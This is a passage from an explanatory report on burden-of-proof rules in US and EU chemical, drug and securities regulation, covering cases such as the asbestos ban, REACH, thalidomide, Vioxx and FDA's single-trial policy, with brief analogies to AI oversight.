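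The full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 1976, by five votes to four, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority held that EPA could assess risks and, where it found a significant one, act before the harm occurred. The court said agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and must sometimes decide with little or no evidence. The majority also reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can justify a rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* treats the close vote as a sign of how hard judges find it to review decisions about the future.

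Some of the best evidence for EPA's rule came later, from the rule's own effects. A national health survey found that the average American's blood lead fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, in step with the lead in petrol.

The second case concerned benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that nobody knew of a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the new limit because, as the Supreme Court later recounted, the law did not let OSHA pursue risk-free workplaces regardless of cost.

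The Supreme Court affirmed that result in 1980 in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, although no opinion won a majority. Justice Stevens, writing for the largest group of justices, held that OSHA must first find a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 parts per million. The evidence of harm at that level was "sketchy at best", in the words of Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), though sufficient to keep the limit. Stevens did not require scientific certainty. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant.

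The courts in the lead and benzene cases both required a significant risk but not proof of injuries, though people often treat the cases as opposites. EPA had tried to show that lead from exhaust was dangerous at the levels people were exposed to, while OSHA had argued that it did not need to make that finding for benzene.

OSHA took years to make the finding. It collected new studies, quantified the risk and restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million, so the original cut had been justified. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later calculated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. Defenders of the ruling can reply that OSHA's second rule was much better supported,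 and that without such a test an agency could impose the lowest feasible limit on any suspected carcinogen.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, looked like an easy case for TSCA. Nobody seriously disputed that inhaling it can cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. EPA began work in 1979, had a panel review more than 100 studies, and concluded in 1986 that the risk was unreasonable. EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), published that July, banned almost all asbestos products in stages. EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million.

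Companies sued over EPA's asbestos ban, and the Fifth Circuit sent the rule back in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The decision rested largely on TSCA's requirement that EPA use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The judges also wanted the costs and benefits of the steps in between, such as warning labels and stricter workplace limits, starting with the mildest. EPA had not calculated them because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was free of risk. The judges answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk, much as the Supreme Court had told OSHA.

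Cost was another problem. By EPA's figures, the whole ban would cost roughly $2–5.5 million per life saved, but the cost varied widely between products. Brakes and similar products accounted for most of the lives saved. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128–227 million, and banning asbestos shingles a third of a life for $23–34 million. EPA argued that the ban would save more lives after 2000, when its calculation ended. The judges refused to let EPA use these uncounted lives to justify any cost, however high, and pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work would remain at risk for more than thirty years after EPA had stopped counting.

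The judges' strongest argument concerned substitutes. The likely replacements for asbestos pipe were iron pipe and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. EPA conceded that making PVC pipe might be as dangerous to an individual worker as making asbestos pipe, and in a separate proceeding it had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to twenty cancer deaths a year. According to a study EPA had commissioned, non-asbestos replacement brakes might also be unsafe in cars designed for asbestos ones. Yet EPA had declined to weigh these dangers, so it could not show that every part of its ban would save lives.

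EPA lost because it had to prove many separate points, not because the standard of proof was exceptionally high. TSCA required "substantial evidence", meaning what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, and the Fifth Circuit acknowledged that this can be less than the weight of the evidence. On paper, that is a lower standard than a deposit adjudicator applies. But for each product, EPA had to show that the ban was reasonable, that milder measures would fail and, once companies produced credible studies of a substitute's dangers, that it had considered them.

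The ruling left EPA free to attempt another ban. The judges upheld the ban for products that companies no longer made, and said that a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars appeared reasonable. But EPA did not try again, and Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered TSCA a dead letter. American use of asbestos fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the 2010s, largely because of workplace limits and lawsuits by injured workers. The lack of bans probably mattered more for chemicals whose victims could not so easily identify the cause of their illness.

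### What the 2016 reform changed

Congress rewrote TSCA in June 2016 with support from both parties and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA now considers only health and the environment when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and weighs costs only when it chooses the remedy. It has about three years to evaluate a chemical and normally two more to write a rule, and it must keep at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way. EPA still carries the burden of persuasion for existing chemicals.

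The default for new chemicals changed more. EPA must now decide on each one before production begins. If it lacks the information to decide, it must restrict the chemical until the company supplies it. Reviews often run past the 90-day limit, and manufacturers complain about the delays.

The reform also let EPA demand tests by order, without first writing a regulation, but courts require evidence for that too. In 2022 EPA ordered seven companies to study the long-term health effects of 1,1,2-trichloroethane. The D.C. Circuit later vacated the orders because EPA had relied on material outside the public record, according to JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order*. E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* described it as the first court ruling on this evidence standard. EPA could try again with a public justification, but two years had passed without the tests.

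### REACH: no data, no market

REACH is the EU's regulation on the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Its first article invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act before the science is certain. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell a substance in the EU in quantities of one tonne a year or more unless they have registered it. Firms therefore bear the burden of producing evidence. The rule also applied to chemicals already in use, after a transition that ended in 2018.

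The amount of data each company must provide depends on how many tonnes it makes or imports a year. Each band in the table adds to the requirements of the band above it.

| Tonnes per company per year | Main data required | Deadline for chemicals already in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties, irritation and gene mutation tests, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae | 2018 |
| 10–100 | A 28-day animal study, screening for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety report | 2018 |
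| 100–1,000 | A 90-day animal study, a study of development before birth, longer tests on aquatic life | 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and development and, in some cases, of cancer | 2010 |

Known carcinogens had to meet the 2010 deadline even at one tonne, while many low-volume chemicals with no warning signs needed only data on physical properties. Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, because a few kilograms of one substance can do more harm than a shipload of another. But it is easy to measure and roughly tracks how much of a chemical people may encounter. AI laws use training computation for similar reasons.

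Separately from registration, REACH has two procedures for deciding whether a chemical is safe enough, and they assign the burden of persuasion differently. Under the restriction procedure, a member state or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) must show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. Otherwise, the substance stays on sale. Two expert committees review the case, and the European Commission decides together with the member states.

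In an authorisation, the authorities first identify a substance of very high concern, for example because it causes cancer or builds up in the body. They must prove only that it has this property, not that anyone's exposure is dangerous. The Commission can then set a date after which nobody may use the substance without permission. An applicant must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

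Under authorisation, unresolved doubt counts against the company. In 2016 the Commission let a supplier go on selling two lead pigments for uses such as industrial paint and road markings. Sweden sued, arguing that safer pigments were available. The EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019 because the Commission had granted it while still unsure about the alternatives, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2021. In the American asbestos case, by contrast, doubt about substitutes had counted against the regulator.

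### What each regime delivered

In TSCA's first forty years, EPA used the law's main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five, including asbestos. After the reform, it evaluated ten chemicals by early 2021, taking about four years for each. EPA first announced in 1979 that it was interested in banning asbestos, and in 2024 it finished a rule covering the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type still imported.

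REACH produced far more data, but the quality did not match the quantity. By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. ECHA checks that each dossier is complete at registration, but it assesses the science in only a sample. In 2018 it examined 286 dossiers and found important safety information missing from 211. It had picked dossiers it suspected of having gaps, so the share across all dossiers was probably lower, but companies had already been selling these chemicals. The Commission later raised the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. A firm that has to produce evidence may do the cheapest work that will get its substance registered, so the regulator still needs staff who can assess the studies.

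The costs were also large. In 2003 the Commission expected direct costs of about €2.3 billion over eleven years, and a later evaluation put companies' costs for the 2010 deadline alone at about €2.1 billion. The Commission has forecast health benefits many times larger, but that forecast depends on assumptions about how much disease chemicals cause, while the registration costs are easier to add up.

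Authorisation saved the authorities less work than they had hoped. Companies sent in so many applications to use chromium compounds, which harden metal surfaces and cause lung cancer, that the Commission asked ECHA to draft a restriction to replace authorisation for these compounds. ECHA published its proposal in 2025.

REACH also did not stop companies from replacing a restricted chemical with a similar one. The EU restricted bisphenol A, which can harm fertility, in the thermal paper used for till receipts from January 2020. Manufacturers switched to the similar bisphenol S, and ECHA found that sales of paper containing it had more than doubled between 2018 and 2019. In 2023 ECHA listed bisphenol S as a substance of very high concern because it also harms reproduction. Regulators can avoid such swaps by restricting a whole family of chemicals, but then they must defend the rule for chemicals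 in it that nobody has studied. Five European countries took this approach in 2023 and proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam.

### Both laws in 2026

REACH still has its original structure. The Commission had planned to propose a revision by the end of 2025, but its internal reviewers rejected the supporting impact assessment that September, and the proposal was delayed. One idea under discussion was to limit registrations to ten years, which would make firms update old data. ECHA planned for its committees to finish their opinions on PFAS during 2026.

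US courts have been reviewing the rules that EPA wrote under the reformed TSCA. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down a 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA's first evaluation, in 2020, found an unreasonable health risk in 47 of 53 uses. Under a new administration, EPA replaced those findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. The 2024 rule then banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 25.

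The judges held that EPA must assess each use separately (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). They also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. In 1991 the same court refused to accept EPA's claim that contractors seldom follow workplace safety rules. Such assumptions decide who benefits when nobody has good data on what workers do. Bergeson (2026, *The East Fork Decision*) expects the ruling to affect the whole TSCA programme.

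EPA must also justify decisions not to regulate a chemical. *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026) concerned decaBDE, a flame retardant that persists in the environment. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for its decisions not to regulate decaBDE further in recyclable articles, waste disposal and sewage.

The 2024 asbestos ban has survived for now, because on 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Industry groups thought the ban went too far, and a union and health organisations thought it did not go far enough, but none had properly shown that it had a legal right to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first TSCA asbestos ban to survive an appeal, in the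 same court that threw out the 1989 ban. The judges never examined EPA's evidence, so the ruling does not show how much evidence would have been enough.

Other rules are still changing. A court paused the case over the solvent perchloroethylene so that EPA could revise its rule (Bloomberg Law, *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule*, 2025). By mid-2026, EPA owed proposed rules on fourteen more chemicals (Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). It was also working on a procedure that would let it leave some uses out of its evaluations (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026).

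Congress held hearings on amending TSCA early in 2026. In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Congress put off the amendments until after the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers (Aidala, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). Congress extended EPA's power to charge companies fees under TSCA only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Those fees help pay for the evaluations that any new restriction depends on.

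## Who must prove what in medicines regulation

Medicines regulators go further than REACH by requiring the company both to supply the data and to persuade them that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. In the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, Congress adopted this default in two steps, each after a disaster.

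### How two disasters moved the burden

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but no law required it to test for toxicity, and it didn't. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. A bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had stalled in Congress, and the deaths hastened its passage in 1938, according to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

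The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But an application took effect automatically, usually after 60 days, unless the FDA objected. The Toxic Substances Control Act later used a similar rule for new chemicals. Under such a rule, protecting the public depends on an official noticing a problem before the deadline.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, while the FDA counts 17 affected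 births in the United States. Kelsey could not prevent all the American cases, partly because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with little supervision. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide this way.

Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. FDA now had to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer start selling one just because FDA had not objected. Companies also had to report serious side effects and prove that their drugs worked.

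A good argument for requiring proof of effectiveness is that every drug has side effects, and nobody can tell whether they are worth tolerating without knowing what the drug achieves. The thalidomide disaster did not directly justify the requirement, since thalidomide's problem was safety and the 1938 Act had already kept it off the American market. Unlike TSCA, the new requirement also applied to products already on sale, namely the drugs that FDA had cleared since 1938. FDA reviewed 3,443 of these products and by 1984 had found 1,051 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

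A company must provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works. A court struck down EPA's asbestos ban for lack of "substantial evidence", but Congress gave the phrase a different meaning for drugs. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the law as requiring "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. A control group lets researchers separate the drug's effect from natural recovery, the placebo effect and bias among the people measuring the results. For decades FDA usually read the law as requiring two such trials.

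### What trials can and cannot show

Companies first test a drug on cells and animals, and then on people in phases. The numbers below are typical.

| Phase | Participants | What it can show | What it usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, which doses people tolerate | Whether the drug treats the disease |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs of benefit, a suitable dose, common side effects | Whether patients live longer or feel better in the long run |
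| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the drug beats a placebo or an existing treatment | Rare harms, harms that take years, effects on people the trial excluded |
| 4, after approval | Thousands to millions of users | Rare harms, long-term use | Whether the drug caused a common illness, unless there is a comparison group |

For a drug taken for years for a condition that is not life-threatening, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on how much safety data to expect. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in all, including 300–600 for six months and 100 for a year. Fewer people are needed for the longer periods because most side effects appear in the first few months. Japan accepted as few as 500 people in all because it required companies to keep monitoring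 patients after the drug went on sale. Real approvals come close to these figures. Among 200 new medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010, companies had studied a median of 1,708 patients for standard medicines and 438 for rare-disease medicines.

Suppose that none of the 1,500 people suffers liver failure. The drug may be harmless to the liver, but they may also have been lucky. If the true rate of liver failure is *r*, each patient escapes with probability 1 − *r*, and all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

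(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,500 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. If five million people took the drug, 10,000 could suffer liver failure. With the 100 patients who took the drug for a year, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

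The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero, but it is still a useful check on claims of safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The same arithmetic applies to AI testing. A developer that puts 1,500 dangerous requests to a model and gets no harmful answer has ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 500, and only if real users ask in similar ways.

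Finding a rare harm takes many more people. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000, a company would need to treat 30,000 patients. Regulators accept this limit in their guideline and do not expect trials to describe harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. Combining the results of several trials can reveal a rare harm that no single trial would show (Onakpoya, 2017, *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*).

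### Rofecoxib

Even common harms can escape notice. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was meant to relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in which about 5,000 people took the drug showed no increase in heart attacks.

The first warning came in 2000 from a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The rofecoxib group had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Since nobody took a placebo, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation. At the time FDA could not directly order a company to run a new safety study or change the label of a drug already on sale, and it did not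 agree on new label wording with Merck until April 2002.

A trial called APPROVe settled the question. Merck had set it up to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, and this time the comparison group took a placebo. Among about 2,600 patients, those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then about 80 million people worldwide had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

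The difference in APPROVe was about one extra event a year for every 140 patients, well above the 1 in 500 that 1,500 patients could rule out. The approval trials missed it because they were mostly short and heart attacks are already common among older people with arthritis, so a few more cases do not stand out the way a cluster of babies with missing limbs does. The 1995 guideline called for larger trials where a drug might add to an already common illness, but a company has to suspect the danger before it designs such a trial.

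Whether Merck and FDA should have acted earlier is still disputed. A Swiss team led by Peter Jüni combined the trials and concluded in 2004 that the evidence had been strong enough by the end of 2000. Merck could reply that the other trials available in 2000 had conflicting results. Either way, once FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999, doubt about its heart risks was no longer enough to keep it off the market. Congress gave FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes in 2007.

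### Drug lag

Delaying new drugs can also kill people. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs that had become available in Britain and the United States since 1962. He described a "drug lag" in which many drugs reached British patients years earlier, and nearly four times as many were sold only in Britain as only in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen from about 40 before the 1962 amendments to about 16 afterwards. He found no matching improvement in their quality and concluded that the amendments had harmed patients overall.

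Wardell's best-known example was practolol, a type of heart drug called a beta blocker, which he estimated could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But after years of use in Britain, doctors discovered that it could damage the lining of the abdomen and the eyes, sometimes causing blindness. Its maker restricted it to hospital use in the mid-1970s. American patients avoided those injuries, but they waited until 1981 for FDA to approve a beta blocker for survivors of heart attacks, and some of them must have died for lack of one.

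Peltzman's figures have weaknesses. Counting new drugs gives a minor variant of an old drug the same weight as a cure for a fatal disease. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. The FDA's review of older products suggests that many of the drugs companies used to introduce so quickly did not work.

The strongest evidence that delay harms patients comes from the years after 1992, when Congress let FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Review times, which had often been two years or more, fell to about one. Tomas Philipson, an economist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety caused the loss of at most 56,000. They measured benefits partly by sales, so they may have overstated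 the value of drugs that sold well but worked poorly. Even so, FDA had cut delay by paying for more staff, without lowering the standard of proof. From 2001 to 2010, it reviewed drugs faster than its European counterpart, and nearly two-thirds of the drugs approved in both places reached the United States first.

Reviews cause only part of the delay, because trials also take years. Longer trials can produce more evidence, but they delay good drugs, and any requirement to approve AI models would involve the same trade-off. Officials also feel more pressure to avoid approving bad drugs than to avoid delaying good ones, because people injured by a bad drug can testify before Congress, while nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. FDA acknowledges the problem, and for severe diseases it accepts more uncertainty to reduce "the risk of rejecting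 or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy".

### Permission on thinner evidence

In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Unusually, they knew that delay was likely to kill them. In 1992 FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before showing that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company must still provide substantial evidence, but the evidence can be of an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size or the amount of virus in the blood, that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

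The approach worked very well for imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) reports that American cancer deaths changed dramatically as doctors adopted the drug, and that Swedish patients regained normal life expectancy. The approach worked badly for Makena, a hormone injection that FDA approved in 2011 because it seemed to reduce premature births. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found that it neither prevented early births nor made babies healthier. The company fought the withdrawal, and Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

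Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992. Confirmatory trials were unfinished for 104, and 35 of those had missed their planned completion date. A company already selling the drug has little to gain from finishing a trial that might end its sales. Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20, but FDA had given regular approval to 29. Companies had withdrawn another 10, and 7 were unresolved. A 2022 law lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and speeds up withdrawals.

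Emergency authorisation requires even less evidence. Once the health secretary has declared an emergency, FDA may authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that it may be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. In March 2020 FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation in June, as trials began to show no benefit. For COVID-19 vaccines, which healthy people would take, FDA required much more evidence, including trials showing at least 50% protection and a median of two months of follow-up. In April 2021, less than seven weeks after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorised, US health agencies paused its use because surveillance had found six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among roughly 6.8 million doses, a risk the trials were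 too small to establish. Six cases were suspicious because the disorder was so rare, whereas thousands of heart attacks on rofecoxib had been easy to overlook because heart attacks are common.

A regulator can also approve a drug but limit who gets it. In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors and pharmacists could supply it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The evidence of harm was overwhelming, but these conditions let people benefit from the drug if it was unlikely to injure them.

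### The move to a single trial

In February 2026 FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who then headed its centre for vaccines and biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for approval. Confirmatory evidence can mean data on how the drug acts in the body, or trials of the same drug in a related disease. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and FDA already granted it often. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued the studies behind every new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one.

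Prasad and Makary concede the statistical case for requiring two trials. By convention, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Of 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two. Prasad and Makary argue that this protection matters less now that companies understand how their drugs act and rarely test inert substances. A second trial costs $30–150 million and can take years.

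How much protection is lost by requiring one trial instead of two depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials, 100 of them effective, and that each trial passes 90% of effective drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. A single trial passes 90 effective drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Requiring two trials passes 81 effective drugs and probably no useless ones, but rejects 19 drugs that work. If half of the 1,000 drugs are effective, a single trial passes 450 of them and about 12 useless ones, so only about 3% of the drugs that pass are useless. FDA made the same point in its revised draft guidance of June 2026, which warns that the usual 2.5% may be too lenient where there was little reason to expect a drug to work.

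The draft is more cautious than the announcement. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a company relying on one trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is "strong". The draft also supports one of Prasad and Makary's better points, that two identical trials can share the same flaw, so a second copy of a badly designed trial adds little. But two trials of different design are less likely to fail in the same way, and they provide enough patients to judge safety, which a single trial may not. By the rule of three, halving the number of patients doubles the rate of harm that a company could have missed. FDA says that it may ask for a larger, longer or additional trial for this reason.

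Critics questioned both the FDA's new default of a single pivotal trial for most drugs and its legality. Former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Patricia Zettler, an FDA law expert at Ohio State University, said in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* that people already criticised the agency for relying on single trials too often. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought the law might allow the new default.

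FDA has not loosened its standards everywhere. In May 2025 Prasad and Makary raised them for COVID-19 vaccines, saying that the agency would want placebo-controlled trials before approving new ones for healthy people under 65. In 2026 FDA refused to approve a cancer drug that Replimune had tested without a control group. BioSpace's *RFK Jr. defends Makary, claims pharma ‘owns’ Congress and media* reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. defended the decision by saying that every patient had also received another cancer drug, so nobody could tell what Replimune's had contributed.

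For rare diseases, by contrast, FDA has been relaxing its requirements for trial evidence. In September 2025 it said it would accept one trial for some very rare genetic diseases, possibly without a separate control group, if other evidence was strong. A draft from February 2026 covers gene-editing and RNA treatments made for very small numbers of patients, for whom a conventional trial may be impossible. In October FDA announced a further plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs, and one analyst thought it might make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors (Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

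It is unclear how long these changes will last. Makary resigned in 2026, and in July his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from some of the policies Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The one-trial default had also started as a journal article, but by then FDA had written it into the June draft. The agency took comments on that draft until 22 September (Goodwin, 2026, *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*), and even a final version would not bind it. On 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace Diamantas as acting commissioner, and some analysts expect FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Donald Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

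## Who must prove what in financial regulation

Financial regulation has no single rule about who must prove what. A company may sell shares to the public once it has disclosed the risks, even if the shares are a bad investment. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and supervisors then oversee it, partly through stress tests and capital buffers. American regulators who want to restrict a financial product or company often have to defend their assessment of the costs and benefits in court. Their EU counterpart can ban a product quickly, but only for a few months at a time.

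### Selling after disclosure

A company offering shares to the American public must first file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, finances and risks. SEC staff check the disclosures and can delay the sale until the company fixes them, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved the shares, and anyone who tells buyers otherwise commits a crime. The company therefore has the burden of production, but it does not have to persuade an official that the investment is good.

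Some American states went further and let officials refuse offerings they considered unfair or too risky, a practice called merit review. In 1980 Massachusetts used this power to bar its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering, because the price looked too high for the company's earnings. The case is a famous false alarm because Apple became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but nobody kept a list of the bad offerings that state officials stopped. In 1996 Congress ended state merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

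Disclosure helps only if investors use it, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. The economist George Stigler compared new share issues from before and after the 1933 disclosure law and found that buyers did little better under it. Michael Greenstone and two colleagues studied a 1964 law that extended disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded off the exchanges. Those shares outperformed similar ones by more than 10% as the law was coming into force, which suggests that investors valued the information.

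### What American courts found missing

The SEC has a harder task when it writes a rule, because it must consider the effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation (companies' ability to raise money). According to JD Supra, the D.C. Circuit had already ruled against the SEC in 2005 and 2010 before it decided *Business Roundtable v. S.E.C.* (2011).

That case was about who pays to challenge a company's directors. Shareholders who want to replace directors normally have to pay to send out their own voting papers, while the company pays for the board's. In 2010 the SEC decided that shareholders who had held at least 3% of the votes for three years could add their candidates to the company's papers, as UNSW's *SEC Proxy Access Rule Vacated* explains. Congress had just confirmed that the SEC had the power to do this. Two business groups sued before anyone could use the rule.

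The D.C. Circuit vacated the SEC's proxy access rule. *D.C. Circuit Court Vacates Proxy Access Rule* quotes the judges' complaint that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". The SEC had not estimated what boards would spend opposing shareholders' candidates, although figures from earlier contests were available. It had relied on two studies that the judges found unpersuasive to show that the rule would improve companies' performance. In counting the benefits, it had assumed that shareholders would use the rule often, but in counting the costs, it had assumed they would seldom do so. It had not properly answered commenters who feared that union and state pension funds would use the threat of a nomination to win concessions for themselves.

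The inconsistency about how often shareholders would use the rule was an error, but the demand for better evidence of benefits is harder to defend because no company had yet operated under the rule. *The Long Road Back* (2012), a law review article, calls the rule clearly flawed but doubts that a poor cost-benefit analysis was the reason.

When the SEC unexpectedly suspended the rule in October 2010 because of the lawsuit, the companies most exposed to it lost value relative to others, according to a study by Bo Becker and two colleagues. Investors apparently expected the rule to help. Most of the largest American companies later adopted similar provisions under pressure from pension funds, but shareholders have hardly ever used them. The business groups probably overestimated the rule's costs, and the SEC may have overestimated its benefits.

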